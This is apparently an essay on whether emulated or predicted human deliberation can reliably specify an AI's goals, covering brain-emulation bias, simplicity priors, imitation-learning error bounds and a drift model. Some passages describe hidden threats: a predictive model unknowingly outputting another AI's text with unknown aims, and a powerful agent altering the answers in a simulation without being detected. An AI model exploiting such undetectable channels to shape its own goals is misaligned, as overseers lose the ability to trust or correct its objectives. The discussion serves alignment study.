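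**Sleep** uses computing time and produces no useful work. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that emulates a human mind, Emma, and saves money by returning her to an earlier, well-rested state whenever she would otherwise sleep. For many bureaucratic tasks, the company finds, she is most productive when she believes she has just had a nap and a nice vacation. If a builder did this to a deliberator, each session would start with a fresh mind that had lost its latest thoughts or knew them only from notes. Doubts that would have surfaced after a night's sleep would never surface, and verdicts would lean towards first impressions, probably cheerful ones. Emma is fictional, so the example shows how a reasonable way to save money could produce a bias, but it gives no evidence of the bias's size.

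**Population averages** fill in whatever the scan does not reveal. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that departures from the typical pattern may matter especially, because they can be what makes one person different from another. Even in the roundworm *C. elegans*, as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two adults of the same age and sex, and genetically identical flies can have different lasting preferences for turning left or right. Using averages would probably bias emulations towards the typical person in the database, which would remove some of the dissent from a panel. This direction of bias has the best support of any discussed here, because replacing individual values with averages necessarily removes individual differences.

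But averaging the parameters of many brains does not necessarily produce an average person. Suppose that a neuron works properly when two of its settings multiply to 9. It works in one brain with settings of 1 and 9, and in another with settings of 9 and 1. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so the averaged neuron does not work. Real neurons can have the same problem, since different sets of electrical properties can produce the same activity. Bradley and Saad give Emma averages from thousands of brains, and she starts out so incoherent that correcting her takes the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. Tuning a broken average until it talks sensibly could produce any of several sensible minds with different values, and the brains that went into the average would not determine which one.

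### What researchers have emulated

As of September 2025, nobody had emulated a mammal, and the most complete work was on animals with very small nervous systems. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing models on ten dimensions, and none did well on all of them. They introduced the term *minimal brain emulation* for the least a model must include to count as an emulation. A model that meets this minimum can still be inaccurate, so its accuracy has to be measured separately against the animal.

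*C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published the first map of their connections in 1986. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's full range of behaviour. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, simulates 136 of the neurons in a body that moves through a simulated environment and receives sensory feedback from it. The team checked the electrical responses of five representative neurons against recordings from real cells, and derived the parameters of the others by grouping neurons with similar functions. They also compared the correlations between neurons' activity with those in recordings from real worms, and showed that the simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical as a real one does. But they set the properties of the synapses by searching for values that reproduced the recorded activity, so a match with that activity is weaker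 evidence that the model's internal mechanisms are right. No model of the worm accounts for neuropeptides, signalling molecules of which the worm's genes encode more than 300.

Simeon and colleagues instead trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. Their best predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds, and they estimated that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

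Young zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and are transparent, so researchers can record most of the brain at once. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model of some 3,000 neurons from the wiring of one fish, and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons would respond to eye position in 20 others. Liu and colleagues modelled the circuit that lets a fish hold its place in a current, and a robot running the model kept its position in moving water by sight alone. Another team recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours and trained a model to predict the activity that followed. Extra training on two other fish did not help. Zanichelli and colleagues expected the wiring diagram of the recorded fish to follow in about a year, which would let modellers compare structure and activity in the same animal.

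Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and have used them to model the whole brain. These models have correctly predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits involved in feeding and grooming. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain exist, but they use simplified neurons and mainly test whether computers can run simulations that large.

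These results show that a wiring diagram can predict some things it was not fitted to, which is encouraging for scale separation. The tests cover reflexes and feeding over seconds or minutes, and nobody has checked an emulated animal's judgement over a period long enough that its connections would have changed. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations. They want tests that disturb particular neurons and compare the responses, because several different models often fit recordings of undisturbed activity.

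### Whether a faulty emulation gives itself away

Some critics of indirect normativity argue that minds are too fragile to specify from data. If someone randomly changes a few bits in a computer's memory, the program may crash, and a slightly wrong copy of a brain might be similarly useless. Christiano replied that fragility makes the specification easier, because a slightly wrong model of a person will make bad predictions, so anyone who has observed the person can quickly reject it. He added that crashes caused by random bit changes have little bearing on how well someone can predict a computer, unless they expect such changes.

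The reply works well for gross errors, since testing would quickly expose an emulation that stammers, forgets its children or cannot follow a sentence. Its defenders can also argue that small errors will either do little harm, because minds are robust, or cause obvious failures that builders can fix, because minds are fragile.

The dilemma assumes that all of a person's abilities are equally fragile. Someone with depression may speak fluently, recognize friends and do arithmetic as well as ever, and still judge the future very differently than before. An emulation with a similar fault would pass most tests of whether it is the right person. Testers could detect the fault by asking about the future and comparing the answers with the person's earlier ones. Christiano's method therefore still works if the records cover the affected judgements.

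Errors that take months to appear are much harder to detect. Suppose an emulation lacks the slow remodelling of connections between neurons. In the first week it matches everything that friends remember about the person. By the sixth month of simulated thought, its beliefs have drifted away from those the real person would have reached, but the scan destroyed the brain, so there is no real person to ask. A non-destructive scan would leave someone to compare, but that person would have spent the six months living an ordinary life instead of thinking in a sealed room. A changed opinion is not in itself a sign of a fault either, since the deliberation is meant to let opinions change.

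A defender of Christiano could answer that slow processes leave traces in long records. If builders had ten years of data on how someone's views developed, they would reject a model without remodelling because it would fail to predict the later years from the earlier ones. This answer works for errors that take months, but researchers do not have such data for any brain, since the longest recordings are at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life. The answer also does not rule out errors that first matter after centuries of thought. Whether such errors stay small is a separate question about how deliberations develop over time.

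Another of Christiano's defences was to use a rough model of a person only to identify an instruction, such as doing whatever people want and asking them when the time comes. A poor model of Alice might be good enough to establish that she would want the AI to ask her. This is much safer as long as the AI can ask the real Alice. If the AI instead asks a simulated Alice, as Christiano allowed, her answer will reflect any errors in the emulation.

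### A moral reason to build a cruder copy

More detail would reduce many of these errors, but it might also create a being that can suffer. In a draft of *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024), Bradley and Saad assume that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance, given the evidence, that it has moral interests of its own. By that standard, builders can have obligations to an emulation without proof that it is conscious. Emma's makers erase her memory, deceive her about where she is, induce fear to remove unwanted thoughts and put her through simulated bereavements. Bradley and Saad argue that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems.

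Simulated deliberation would multiply the number of people at risk. Averaging requires many runs, and a thousand runs of a twelve-person panel, each lasting a subjective year, would add up to 12,000 years of human life. The builder would have to decide whether to delete, store or keep running 12,000 people. Sealing the deliberation makes this harder, because the people inside cannot talk to anyone outside.

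A conscientious builder therefore has a reason to choose a stand-in that is less likely to feel anything, and this choice can affect the verdict. The obvious parts to leave out of an emulation are those that seem most closely connected with feeling, such as neuromodulators and a body that can be in pain. If people need those parts to understand why suffering is bad, a panel without them may give suffering too little weight. The size of this effect is disputable. A doctor who has never had a migraine can still learn from patients to take migraine seriously, and an emulation with Alice's memories would remember pain even if it could no longer feel any. But those memories might move the emulation less each year if nothing in it could respond to them.

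Removing parts may not even protect the emulation. Before Emma becomes coherent, her mental processes resemble dreaming or psychosis, and Bradley and Saad think she plausibly has emotions and conscious thoughts in that state. Their draft cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's objection to putting conscious systems into such partly functional states. A half-detailed emulation could therefore be worse than either alternative, with poor judgement and a miserable inner life. This gives builders a reason to use a predictor or a language model instead, since these have less in common with a human brain. But Bradley and Saad extend their challenges to advanced successors of today's language models, so switching may only postpone the problem.

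Builders could instead make a faithful emulation and treat it well. They could ask for consent before the scan, tell the emulated people the truth, let them rest, and store them at the end instead of deleting them. Bradley and Saad do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible. Good treatment would also remove some sources of bias, because people who sleep and keep their memories are closer to the people whose verdict the builders want. But each run would cost more, leaving fewer runs to average. Builders would also have to give up some of the usual safety measures. For example, Emma's makers give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values, and someone with that aversion cannot take part in a deliberation about what people value.

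## Predictors trained on human judgements

A builder who cannot scan a person's brain can instead train a predictor on that person's answers to many questions. Christiano's 2012 post includes a version of this idea, in which a person sits in a closed room. The post defines that person as the simplest model consistent with the observed inputs and outputs.

"Simplest" usually means shortest when written as a computer program. The definition needs a rule like this because the record contains nothing about questions that nobody has asked. Two programs could each store every recorded answer in a table and so fit the record perfectly, but one could answer "yes" to all other questions and the other "no". A preference for short programs eliminates both, because a table of a million answers is very long, and the habits of thought that produced the answers probably take less space to describe. Physicists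 have used a similar preference very successfully. With people, though, more than one short program may remain, and those programs may disagree about the verdict.

### Two models and a million quick answers

Suppose that a city collects a million judgements on policy proposals, each made within one minute. Every proposal has a benefit v that people see immediately, and a hidden cost h that they notice only after thinking for a while. Two models could explain the record:

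- Model A approves a proposal if v > 0.
- Model B approves it if v − w(t)h > 0, where t is the time spent thinking, and the weight w(t) rises from 0 at one minute to 1 at ten hours.

At one minute, both models approve a proposal with v = 3 and h = 5. At ten hours, model A still approves it, while model B calculates 3 − 5 = −2 and rejects it. Both models fit all million recorded judgements equally well. Holding back part of the record as a test set would not distinguish them, because people made those judgements in a minute too.

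The learner's built-in preferences therefore determine which model it favours. In the standard formal version, each program starts with a probability proportional to 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. Model A is shorter because it does not have to describe hidden costs or how people come to notice them. If it is shorter by 10 bits, the learner starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. Each new judgement multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two models gave it. For a quick judgement that ratio is 1, so after a million quick judgements the odds are still 1,024 to 1.

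A few slow judgements would change this by putting model B ahead, which a million quick ones could not do. Suppose that people are somewhat erratic, so that even the correct model predicts only 90% of slow judgements. Each ten-hour judgement on a proposal where the models disagree then shifts the odds by a factor of nine. After three rejections, model A is still slightly ahead, at 1.4 to 1. A fourth puts model B ahead at 6.4 to 1.

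The preference for short programs also means that the learner in this example initially favours programs in which reflection changes nothing, because describing how someone changes their mind takes extra code. Retraining with new random numbers would not remove this bias. Long records would help, as they would with emulations. Biographies, letters and minutes of meetings are full of people changing their minds, so the shortest program that fits them might well be one that represents reflection. For reflection longer than any on record, the learner has to extrapolate, and its built-in preferences again determine how.

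Neural networks have built-in biases too, but these aren't stated explicitly as a rule about program length. They depend on the network's architecture, the training method and the data it was previously trained on. Someone who builds a predictor from a neural network may not know which of the two models it would resemble.

### When the simplest program is not a model of the person

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) describes several ways in which a definition based on simplicity can go wrong even with a perfect record of a person's answers. For example, if the universe is deterministic and its laws and starting state have a short description, the shortest program that reproduces the answers may be a simulation of the entire universe, with a note of where to find the person. Such a program does not separate the person from the rest of the universe. Asking it a new question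 would require changing the simulated universe so that the person hears the question, and the definition does not specify how to do this.

Another hazard is that an agent with far greater resources could be simulating the person. That agent could predict what the person will say and, if it can alter the person's surroundings, control the answers without the person noticing. Even if nobody believes this is really happening, it would affect the definition if one of the shortest programs that fit the record contained such an agent. The agent could leave every recorded answer alone and interfere only with the question that determines the verdict, so no check against the record would reveal it.

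The people being modelled could also cause problems if they reason about being modelled and shape their output accordingly. For example, someone who knows that their answers will define the goals of a powerful AI has a reason to answer strategically, and a faithful model would reproduce that strategy. Christiano thought that changing the measure of simplicity or using more specific models of computation might fix individual hazards, but he did not see a ready solution to all of them.

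Similar but more practical worries apply to predictors that learn from large collections of text and other data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such a system as a model of the world together with a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events into training data. The system models writers together with their circumstances, since what people write depends heavily on those circumstances. When a user supplies the beginning of a document, the system infers what sort of world probably produced it and predicts what comes next.

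A builder might ask such a system for the final report of a panel that deliberated for thirty years. In a world with capable AI, a likely explanation for such a long, polished report is that an AI wrote it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a predictive model may predict the output of other AI systems, "potentially unbeknownst to us". In that case, the builder would believe that the verdict came from simulated people when it came from a simulated AI with unknown aims.

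Their main remedy is to choose the conditions carefully, so that the model predicts humans. This is hard because a builder can condition only on observations, not on facts. A heading that reads "written by human citizens" is only an observation, since an AI could have written it. They also point out that a builder who knows only that a model learned to predict can't safely rely on anything about it, because its behaviour outside the training distribution could be arbitrary. They still consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of large language models, but this claim does not extend to verdicts far beyond what people could reach.

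### Building a considered answer from predictions

One way to avoid predicting a century of thought in a single step is to break it into short pieces, each of which a real person could do. Christiano developed this idea in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, starting with a definition of considered judgement. Suppose that someone has a few days to answer a question Q and may reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends. They also have an oracle, J, which immediately answers any other question they ask it. Call their final answer R(Q, J). If the oracle always gives the answer that the person would give with its help, so that J(Q) = R(Q, J) for every Q, then J represents the person's considered judgement, which more reflection of the same kind would not change.

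Chess illustrates why this might be powerful. A person who wants to know whether White can win from some position can list White's moves and ask the oracle about each resulting position. If the oracle's answers are right, the person's answer is right too, and the same reasoning applies at every later position until checkmate. Nobody in the chain thinks for more than a few days, but together they complete a search that no one person could finish.

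No such oracle exists, so Christiano replaces it with a predictor trained on the person's answers. The program keeps a log of questions and answers. To compute J(Q), it adds Q to the log and predicts the next entry. In 1% of cases, it also picks a training question, which the person answers over a few days with J's help, and adds the question and answer to the log. If 10,000 questions come in and each training session takes two days, the person works for about 200 days. A perfect predictor would give exactly the answers the person would give, which is the definition of considered judgement.

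Christiano then shows that his first version fails if the predictor is imperfect. That version chooses training questions at random from all possible computer files, nearly all of which are gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every meaningful question. The person answering the questions may also not answer normally, because anybody who sees 100,000 coin flips spell out a sensible question about scientific method will suspect something odd.

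In his second version, the predictor supplies the training questions. Half of the time, the log entry from a training session is a question with the person's answer, and otherwise it is a question that somebody put to J during the process. The predictor learns from the second kind of entry what J's users ask, and it generates similar questions for training. If it predicts questions well, the training questions have the same distribution as the real ones.

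This is an improvement, but it allocates the person's effort by how common a question is rather than by how much depends on it. Suppose one question in 10,000 is of a kind that decides the verdict. One question in 100 leads to a training session, and half of the sessions add an answer to the log, so the program would record one human answer of the crucial kind for every two million questions. Between those answers, its replies to crucial questions depend on how the predictor generalizes from ordinary ones.

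The definition can also have more than one solution. Chess positions can repeat, and Christiano notes that somebody who forgets this may create a loop to which any value could be assigned. If the answer about position X depends only on the answer about position Y, and vice versa, then "White wins" for both is consistent, and so is "Black wins" for both. Both solutions would pass the test J(Q) = R(Q, J), and which one the program settles on would depend on the predictor's first guesses. Moral questions could easily form loops too, for instance if how much weight to give future people depends on what a good society is, and the reverse. Christiano suggests having the person look for such problems at every step and, if this is not enough, falling back on questions that cannot form loops.

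He acknowledges that all this assumes a very strong predictor. He expected a mediocre predictor to give a mediocre version of the right answer, and he was optimistic that even predictors well below human ability could produce reasonable behaviour. But he also writes that a four-year-old's considered judgement about political economy would probably be no better than the child's immediate reaction, because the child would not know what to ask the oracle. Quality may therefore drop sharply below some threshold instead of declining gradually. A mediocre answer may also be consistently biased in one direction, and nothing in the procedure prevents this. Error bounds for imitation describe how mistakes accumulate when a predictor consults itself many times, but not which way it errs on questions unlike those it was trained on.

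### Acting on uncertainty about the verdict

In *Notes from a Conversation on Act-Based and Goal-Directed Systems*, listed in the March 2016 newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), researcher Jessica Taylor wrote up a discussion with the institute's director, Nate Soares. A goal-directed system pursues an outcome described in terms of its model of the world, while an act-based system chooses each action by predicting, over a short period, what a person would do or approve of.

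In the comments, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed inferring people's values directly from their behaviour, by asking which goal would make the behaviour count as most intelligent. She also considered having an AI predict the result of a very long deliberation, as in Christiano's 2012 post. She wrote that exact predictions might be infeasible, and that it is hard to say what a valid "approximate prediction" is without specifying a goal in some other way, but she still thought the approach worth exploring. The difficulty is serious because two approximations can both be wrong about a verdict, and a builder can't tell which error matters less without knowing what is valuable, which the deliberation was supposed to determine.

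Christiano replied that he also thought exact prediction was infeasible. But he said that if the output of the deliberation defines a utility function U, the AI should choose the action a with the highest expected value of U(a), given its uncertainty about U, rather than guess U and act on the guess. He thought this captured the right notion of approximate prediction. It doesn't require a separate measure of how bad each error is, because every candidate for U already provides one.

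In the example of the city's voters, suppose that adopting a proposal is worth +1 if model A is right about what people would conclude, and −100 if model B is right. An AI that acts on its single best guess picks model A and adopts the proposal, however large the possible loss. An AI that follows Christiano's rule calculates (1,024 × 1 − 100)/1,025, which is about +0.9, and also adopts it. If the possible loss is 10,000 instead, the result is about −8.8 and the second AI declines, even though it gives model B only a one in a thousand chance of being right. Christiano's rule makes an AI cautious when an unlikely error would do great harm, which a point prediction cannot do.

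The calculation still needs the odds of 1,024 to 1, which came from the learner and not from anything people said. In another programming language, model A might be only 2 bits shorter than model B, which gives odds of 4 to 1. With a possible loss of 100, the expected value is then about −19, so the AI rejects the proposal that the first AI adopted. The record and the decision rule are the same in both cases, so this is a verdict flip. Christiano's answer specifies how the AI should use its probabilities, but the starting probabilities are still biased. This bias is harder to see than a plain wrong guess because the AI appears to account for its ignorance.

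Kosoy made a remark elsewhere in the exchange that could serve as a defence. She conceded that measures of simplicity depend on the choice of programming language, but said that all choices that are not contrived lead to similar starting probabilities. A gap of 8 bits between two languages is small, and in ordinary science a modest amount of data removes its effect. But data can do this only if the competing models make different predictions. Models A and B make the same predictions for the million one-minute judgements, so those judgements never correct a small difference in the starting odds.

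Kosoy also doubted that an AI could form useful estimates of U at all. She compared the problem with guessing whether mathematical statements are provable. People developed their intuitions about this on statements with short proofs or refutations, and she argued that a predictor trained in the same way would do very poorly on arbitrary statements. Christiano was less pessimistic, though he agreed that nobody could get an optimal predictor for such a goal. A person can try to satisfy a very elaborate reflective process "to the best of their abilities", and he thought this might be good enough, since the AI only needs to be really competent at shorter-term matters such as gathering resources. Such an AI may well be able to keep options open while people go on thinking. But when it has to choose between irreversible options, it has to rely on its estimate of U, and the starting probabilities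 matter most for those choices.

### Which predictions a builder can check

Taylor preferred short-term prediction because it can be tested. A builder with a mixture of good and bad predictors of human behaviour can compare their predictions with what people do and keep the good ones. There is no comparable test for a procedure that extracts someone's values, so the builder would, as Taylor put it in the comments, more or less have to solve cognitive science on the first attempt. Soares agreed that the ability to test was an advantage, and that defining goals through predictions of people would probably be the best idea for the first powerful general AI systems.

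A mathematical argument supports her view. Someone who always takes the longer route home may like walking and choose well, or dislike walking and choose badly. A theorem about inferring goals from behaviour shows more generally that any goal is compatible with a complete description of what someone does, given a suitable account of their mistakes. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Kosoy's partial reply was that people could eventually understand an alien species' values if thousands of brilliant researchers studied it for generations, so there must be some method that an AI could follow. She agreed that testing the result would be very hard.

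However, the advantage Taylor describes applies only to predictions that can eventually be checked. Predictions about very long deliberation cannot be tested, and neither can value extraction. A builder who accepts her argument has a reason to use people's short-term judgements instead of the predicted verdict of long deliberation. Kosoy thought this very dangerous, and compared it to giving an ape access to the controls of nuclear missiles.

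Longer predictions may also require the predictor to plan. Taylor suggested that recognizing shallow patterns might be enough to predict what someone says after a minute. Predicting what they say after two weeks of work on a hard problem requires competent planning, because the predictor has to work out which lines of thought are worth following. She described a predictor that is very good at planning towards a goal but only mediocre at inferring which goal the person has. It would predict plans well during training and then occasionally produce a skilful plan for the wrong goal. Taylor concluded that a very accurate predictor is safe but a fairly accurate one may not be. Christiano hoped that a mediocre predictor would give mediocre answers, but if Taylor is right, it will not always do so.

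Others in the discussion were less worried. One pointed out that a learner does not need hand-made knowledge of weather to predict it, so it could presumably learn to predict planners as well. Another argued that any model with a faulty way of reasoning has a closely related model without the fault, which will predict better, and that the learner will switch to it once some examples distinguish the two. This argument holds whenever such examples exist. Models A and B are closely related in this way, but the learner did not switch because the record contained no slow judgements to distinguish them.

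### Predicting slow judgements from fast ones

Slow judgements are expensive, so the builder of a predictor can collect a few of them and many fast ones. If an expert charges $50 an hour and needs two hours to assess a scientific paper, one assessment costs $100, which would also buy 120 one-minute reactions. Builders hope the model can use the fast judgements to learn what a person is like, and the slow ones to learn how reflection changes such a person's views.

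In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested how well a range of standard algorithms could predict slow judgements after training on a mix of slow and fast ones. Participants judged whether political statements were true and made Fermi estimates (rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities), two tasks designed so that thinking longer should help. They gave about 25,000 judgements in all, after different amounts of time. The researchers concluded that their dataset had serious limitations and that a good test of the idea would need further work. The study therefore shows how to pose the problem, but it is weak evidence either way on whether fast judgements can replace slow ones. Its tasks also had correct answers that participants could converge on by thinking longer, which may not be true of moral questions.

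Even a successful version would leave a gap between the slowest judgement on record and the deliberation the builder wants. Suppose that support for a policy is 80% after one minute of thought, 70% after ten minutes and 65% after a hundred. In one model, each tenfold increase in time has half the effect of the one before, so support levels off at 60%. In another, people keep finding new objections after the first ten minutes, and support falls by 5 points with every tenfold increase. Both models fit all three measurements exactly. After a century, or about 53 million minutes, the first predicts 60% support and the second about 36%, so the policy would have majority support only under the first. At a thousand minutes, about two working days, the models predict 62.5% and 60%. Detecting a difference that small reliably with a simple random sample takes several thousand people, each of whom would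 have to think for two days.

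## Whether errors fade or grow as deliberation continues

A builder who cannot check a prediction about a century of thought might still trust it if small errors shrank along the way. Everyday experience gives some reason to hope they would. Someone who is cold and exhausted thinks badly about hard philosophical questions, so it helps them most to get warm and sleep first, and once rested they can plan the next improvement better. In an online debate about idealized reflection, one defender remarked that people organize philosophy conferences only because they expect to reach better conclusions that way. Slightly flawed simulated people might likewise notice and repair their flaws, and reach the same conclusions as real people.

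Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Real people who reflect for long enough reach a view that further reflection would not change.
2. They would reach the same view from any starting point close to their actual one.
3. The stand-in starts close enough.
4. The stand-in notices and corrects mistakes as real people would.
5. The simulation, or the AI's prediction of it, covers enough time for this to happen.

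In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano described his approach as letting reflection run until one expects it to have "converged adequately". He saw an advantage in this because a builder would need no theory of how the deliberators' minds are organized, and would only have to predict what happens as they reflect, including how a committee would work out a compromise. Kosoy's example assumes convergence. She imagined aliens who hold red cubes sacred and blue eggs abhorrent, but disagree about blue cubes. If it is a logical fact that with enough time they would all decide blue cubes are sacred, an AI serving them should value blue cubes now.

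Premises 2 and 4 are the doubtful ones. In the same exchange, Christiano himself offered a simple model of people whose preferences conflict with their preferences about those preferences, and whose views after reflection depend on the path it took. Premise 2 fails for such people. Premise 4 fails when the flaw is in the faculty that would correct it. For example, the emulation of Alice that is always slightly less moved by other people's pain than she is can look up the death toll of a famine if it has the wrong number. But when it asks itself whether it cares enough about famine, it consults the same weakened feeling and finds nothing wrong.

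### A model of the gap

Imagine that participants rate a policy from 0 to 10 after each round of discussion. Let g(n) be the stand-in's rating after round n, minus the rating that real people would give at that point. A very simple model of how this gap develops is

g(n+1) = λ g(n) + β

The constant push, β, is how far the stand-in moves away from real people in each round because it reacts to the discussion a little differently. The multiplier, λ, is the share of the existing gap that survives into the next round. Discussion shrinks gaps if λ is below 1, preserves them if it equals 1 and widens them if it is above 1. With β = 0.01 and no gap at the start, the model gives these results:

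| Rounds | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 points | 0.10 points | 0.13 points |
| 50 | 0.10 points | 0.50 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 0.10 points | 1.0 point | off the scale |

With λ = 0.9, the gap settles at β/(1 − λ), which is 0.1 points. With λ = 1.05, it passes 10 points, the largest gap the scale allows, in round 81. After ten rounds the three cases are almost indistinguishable, so a close match between the stand-in and people in a short trial is little evidence of how well they will match in a long one.

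The model also shows that the hopeful argument can fail even when errors fade. If λ = 0.9, a stand-in that starts 2 points out is only about 0.01 points out after 50 rounds, apart from the effect of the push, so premise 3 matters less than it seems to. But the push acts again in every round, and its long-run effect depends heavily on how strongly discussion corrects errors. At λ = 0.99 the gap settles at 1 point, and at λ = 0.999 it would eventually cover the whole scale, even though errors fade in both cases.

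In a real discussion, λ depends on what happens after someone makes a small error. It is low when something outside the conversation contradicts them, such as a calculation, an experiment or a colleague who was there. Strong convictions can also lower it, because people tend to return to them after drifting away. When the question is how to weigh one good against another, there may be nothing to correct the person, which would put λ near 1. λ rises above 1 when a group's lean leads it to do things that strengthen the lean. A panel that already favours cheap policies may ask for more briefings on cost, find people who mention cost more persuasive, and choose its next topic to match. Simulated panels of language models have drifted in some experiments, but either λ or β could cause such drift.

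One person can have a different λ for each subject. If mistakes about facts shrink by 10% a round while mistakes about values grow by 5%, the emulation of Alice could become very well informed and still reach a verdict that the real Alice would find appalling.

λ can also change with the size of the gap. Let it be 0.9 while the gap is at most 1 point, because friends notice small lapses and talk the person round, and 1.05 beyond that, because the person has by then found new friends. A push of 0.01 is still harmless and leads to a gap of 0.1. A push of 0.11 takes the gap past 1 point in round 23 and to the end of the scale by round 51. A push eleven times as large thus produces a gap a hundred times as large, and a builder who had tested only the small push would have seen no sign of this.

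### What researchers have proved about imitation

The closest thing to a theory of λ comes from imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert, such as a driver, from recorded examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's own actions determine the situations it meets later. If the expert always stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain no examples of how to get back from the edge. A small steering error then takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another.

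*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result exactly. If a learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and each of T steps carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the excess does grow with the square of T. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10, although 100 separate predictions would contain only 0.1 errors on average. With 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, the largest total penalty possible, so it guarantees nothing.

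In an example by Kääriäinen, a learner predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous output as input. Each output is a yes or a no, and one mistake reverses all the later answers until another mistake reverses them again. With the same ε, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps and about 284 in 1,000.

A milder bound holds if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can add when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is the learner's error rate in the situations the learner itself creates, the excess cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length T. Ross and colleagues note that u is of the order of 1/(1 − e^(−δ)) when the effects of a disturbance die away at rate δ. A disturbance that shrinks to a fraction λ at each step has e^(−δ) = λ, so u is roughly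 1/(1 − λ), the same factor that multiplies the push in the gap model. This factor is 10 when λ = 0.9 and grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, a method for reaching a low error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. They let the learner act, ask the expert what he or she would have done at each point, add the answers to the training data and train the learner again. They used DAgger to train programs to play a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Christiano's predictor with an oracle is trained in a similar way, because a person answers the kinds of questions that arise while the predictor is in use.

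### When length does no harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic cost is often avoidable even without asking the expert again. Their learner trains on recordings alone, using the logarithmic loss, a penalty that becomes very large when the learner gave a low probability to something the expert did. Language models train on the same loss. Let n be the number of complete recordings, R the range of the total payoff for the whole task, and |Π| the number of policies under consideration, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ (here δ is the chance that the guarantee fails) the learner falls short of the expert by at most

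8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not include the number of steps. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, 1,400 recordings are enough to keep the shortfall within 10% of R, whether a recording has ten steps or ten thousand. The proof compares whole recordings. A policy that would have departed from the expert at any point fits that recording badly, and a longer recording has more points that can reveal a bad policy.

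The bound is independent of length only if the total payoff stays within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals the number of steps and the shortfall grows in proportion to it. The learner also has to use largely the same parameters at every step, since learning a separate rule for each step makes the bound depend on length again. The candidate policies also have to include the expert's own.

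Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural networks that copied expert networks of the same design, which ensured that the last condition held. On a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, longer tasks did not make the copy noticeably worse. On a language task that required closing open brackets in the right order, the copy got worse as the sequences got longer. Longer sequences also needed a more complex expert, as measured by the size of its weights. Deliberation probably resembles the bracket task more than the walking one, because someone thirty years into an argument has to keep track of which objections are still open, while a walker needs to know only its present position and speed.

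### What carries over to deliberation

The basic mechanism applies fully here. Whatever a simulated citizen says becomes part of what everyone responds to next, so the simulated citizens soon face conversations that no real person has had. A deliberation also meets the condition on payoff. People act on the verdict once, so the stakes don't grow with the number of rounds, and a mistake that the group corrects before the verdict does no harm. Ross and Bagnell's setting is harsher because every wrong step there may be penalized.

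An emulation or a language model uses the same parameters at every step, as the 2024 result requires, but real people are not perfectly consistent experts. Foster and colleagues proved that when the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of the number of recordings. If every step also has its own payoff, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length, and asking the expert for corrections does not help in general.

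It is much harder to meet the condition that the person's own way of thinking is among the candidates. A sufficiently detailed emulation might meet it. A language model with a one-page persona does not, since a page cannot determine how the person would respond to everything they might hear. When no candidate matches the expert, the bound for the simplest form of imitation includes an extra error multiplied by R and the number of steps. This error is a bias, so more recordings do not reduce it. Foster and colleagues could remove the dependence on length only by assuming that some candidate is close to the expert over entire recordings. For a century of deliberation, that comes close to assuming that the imitation stays accurate.

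The most serious mismatch is that n in the 2024 result counts complete demonstrations of the full task, and nobody has even one recording of a person thinking for a century. DAgger does not fill this gap. A builder could let stand-ins deliberate for thirty simulated years, show Alice the transcript and ask what she would say next, but she would answer as someone who had just read a very long transcript rather than someone who had spent thirty years taking part.

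One result of Foster and colleagues does favour the hopeful argument. They constructed a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very complicated, but any mistake in it is easy to repair at the second step. A learner that has only recordings of the expert must copy the complicated move, which takes a great many recordings, while one that can ask the expert for corrections quickly learns to make the repair. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it suggests that a builder should put more effort into copying how people change their minds than into copying their opening opinions.

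### Path dependence

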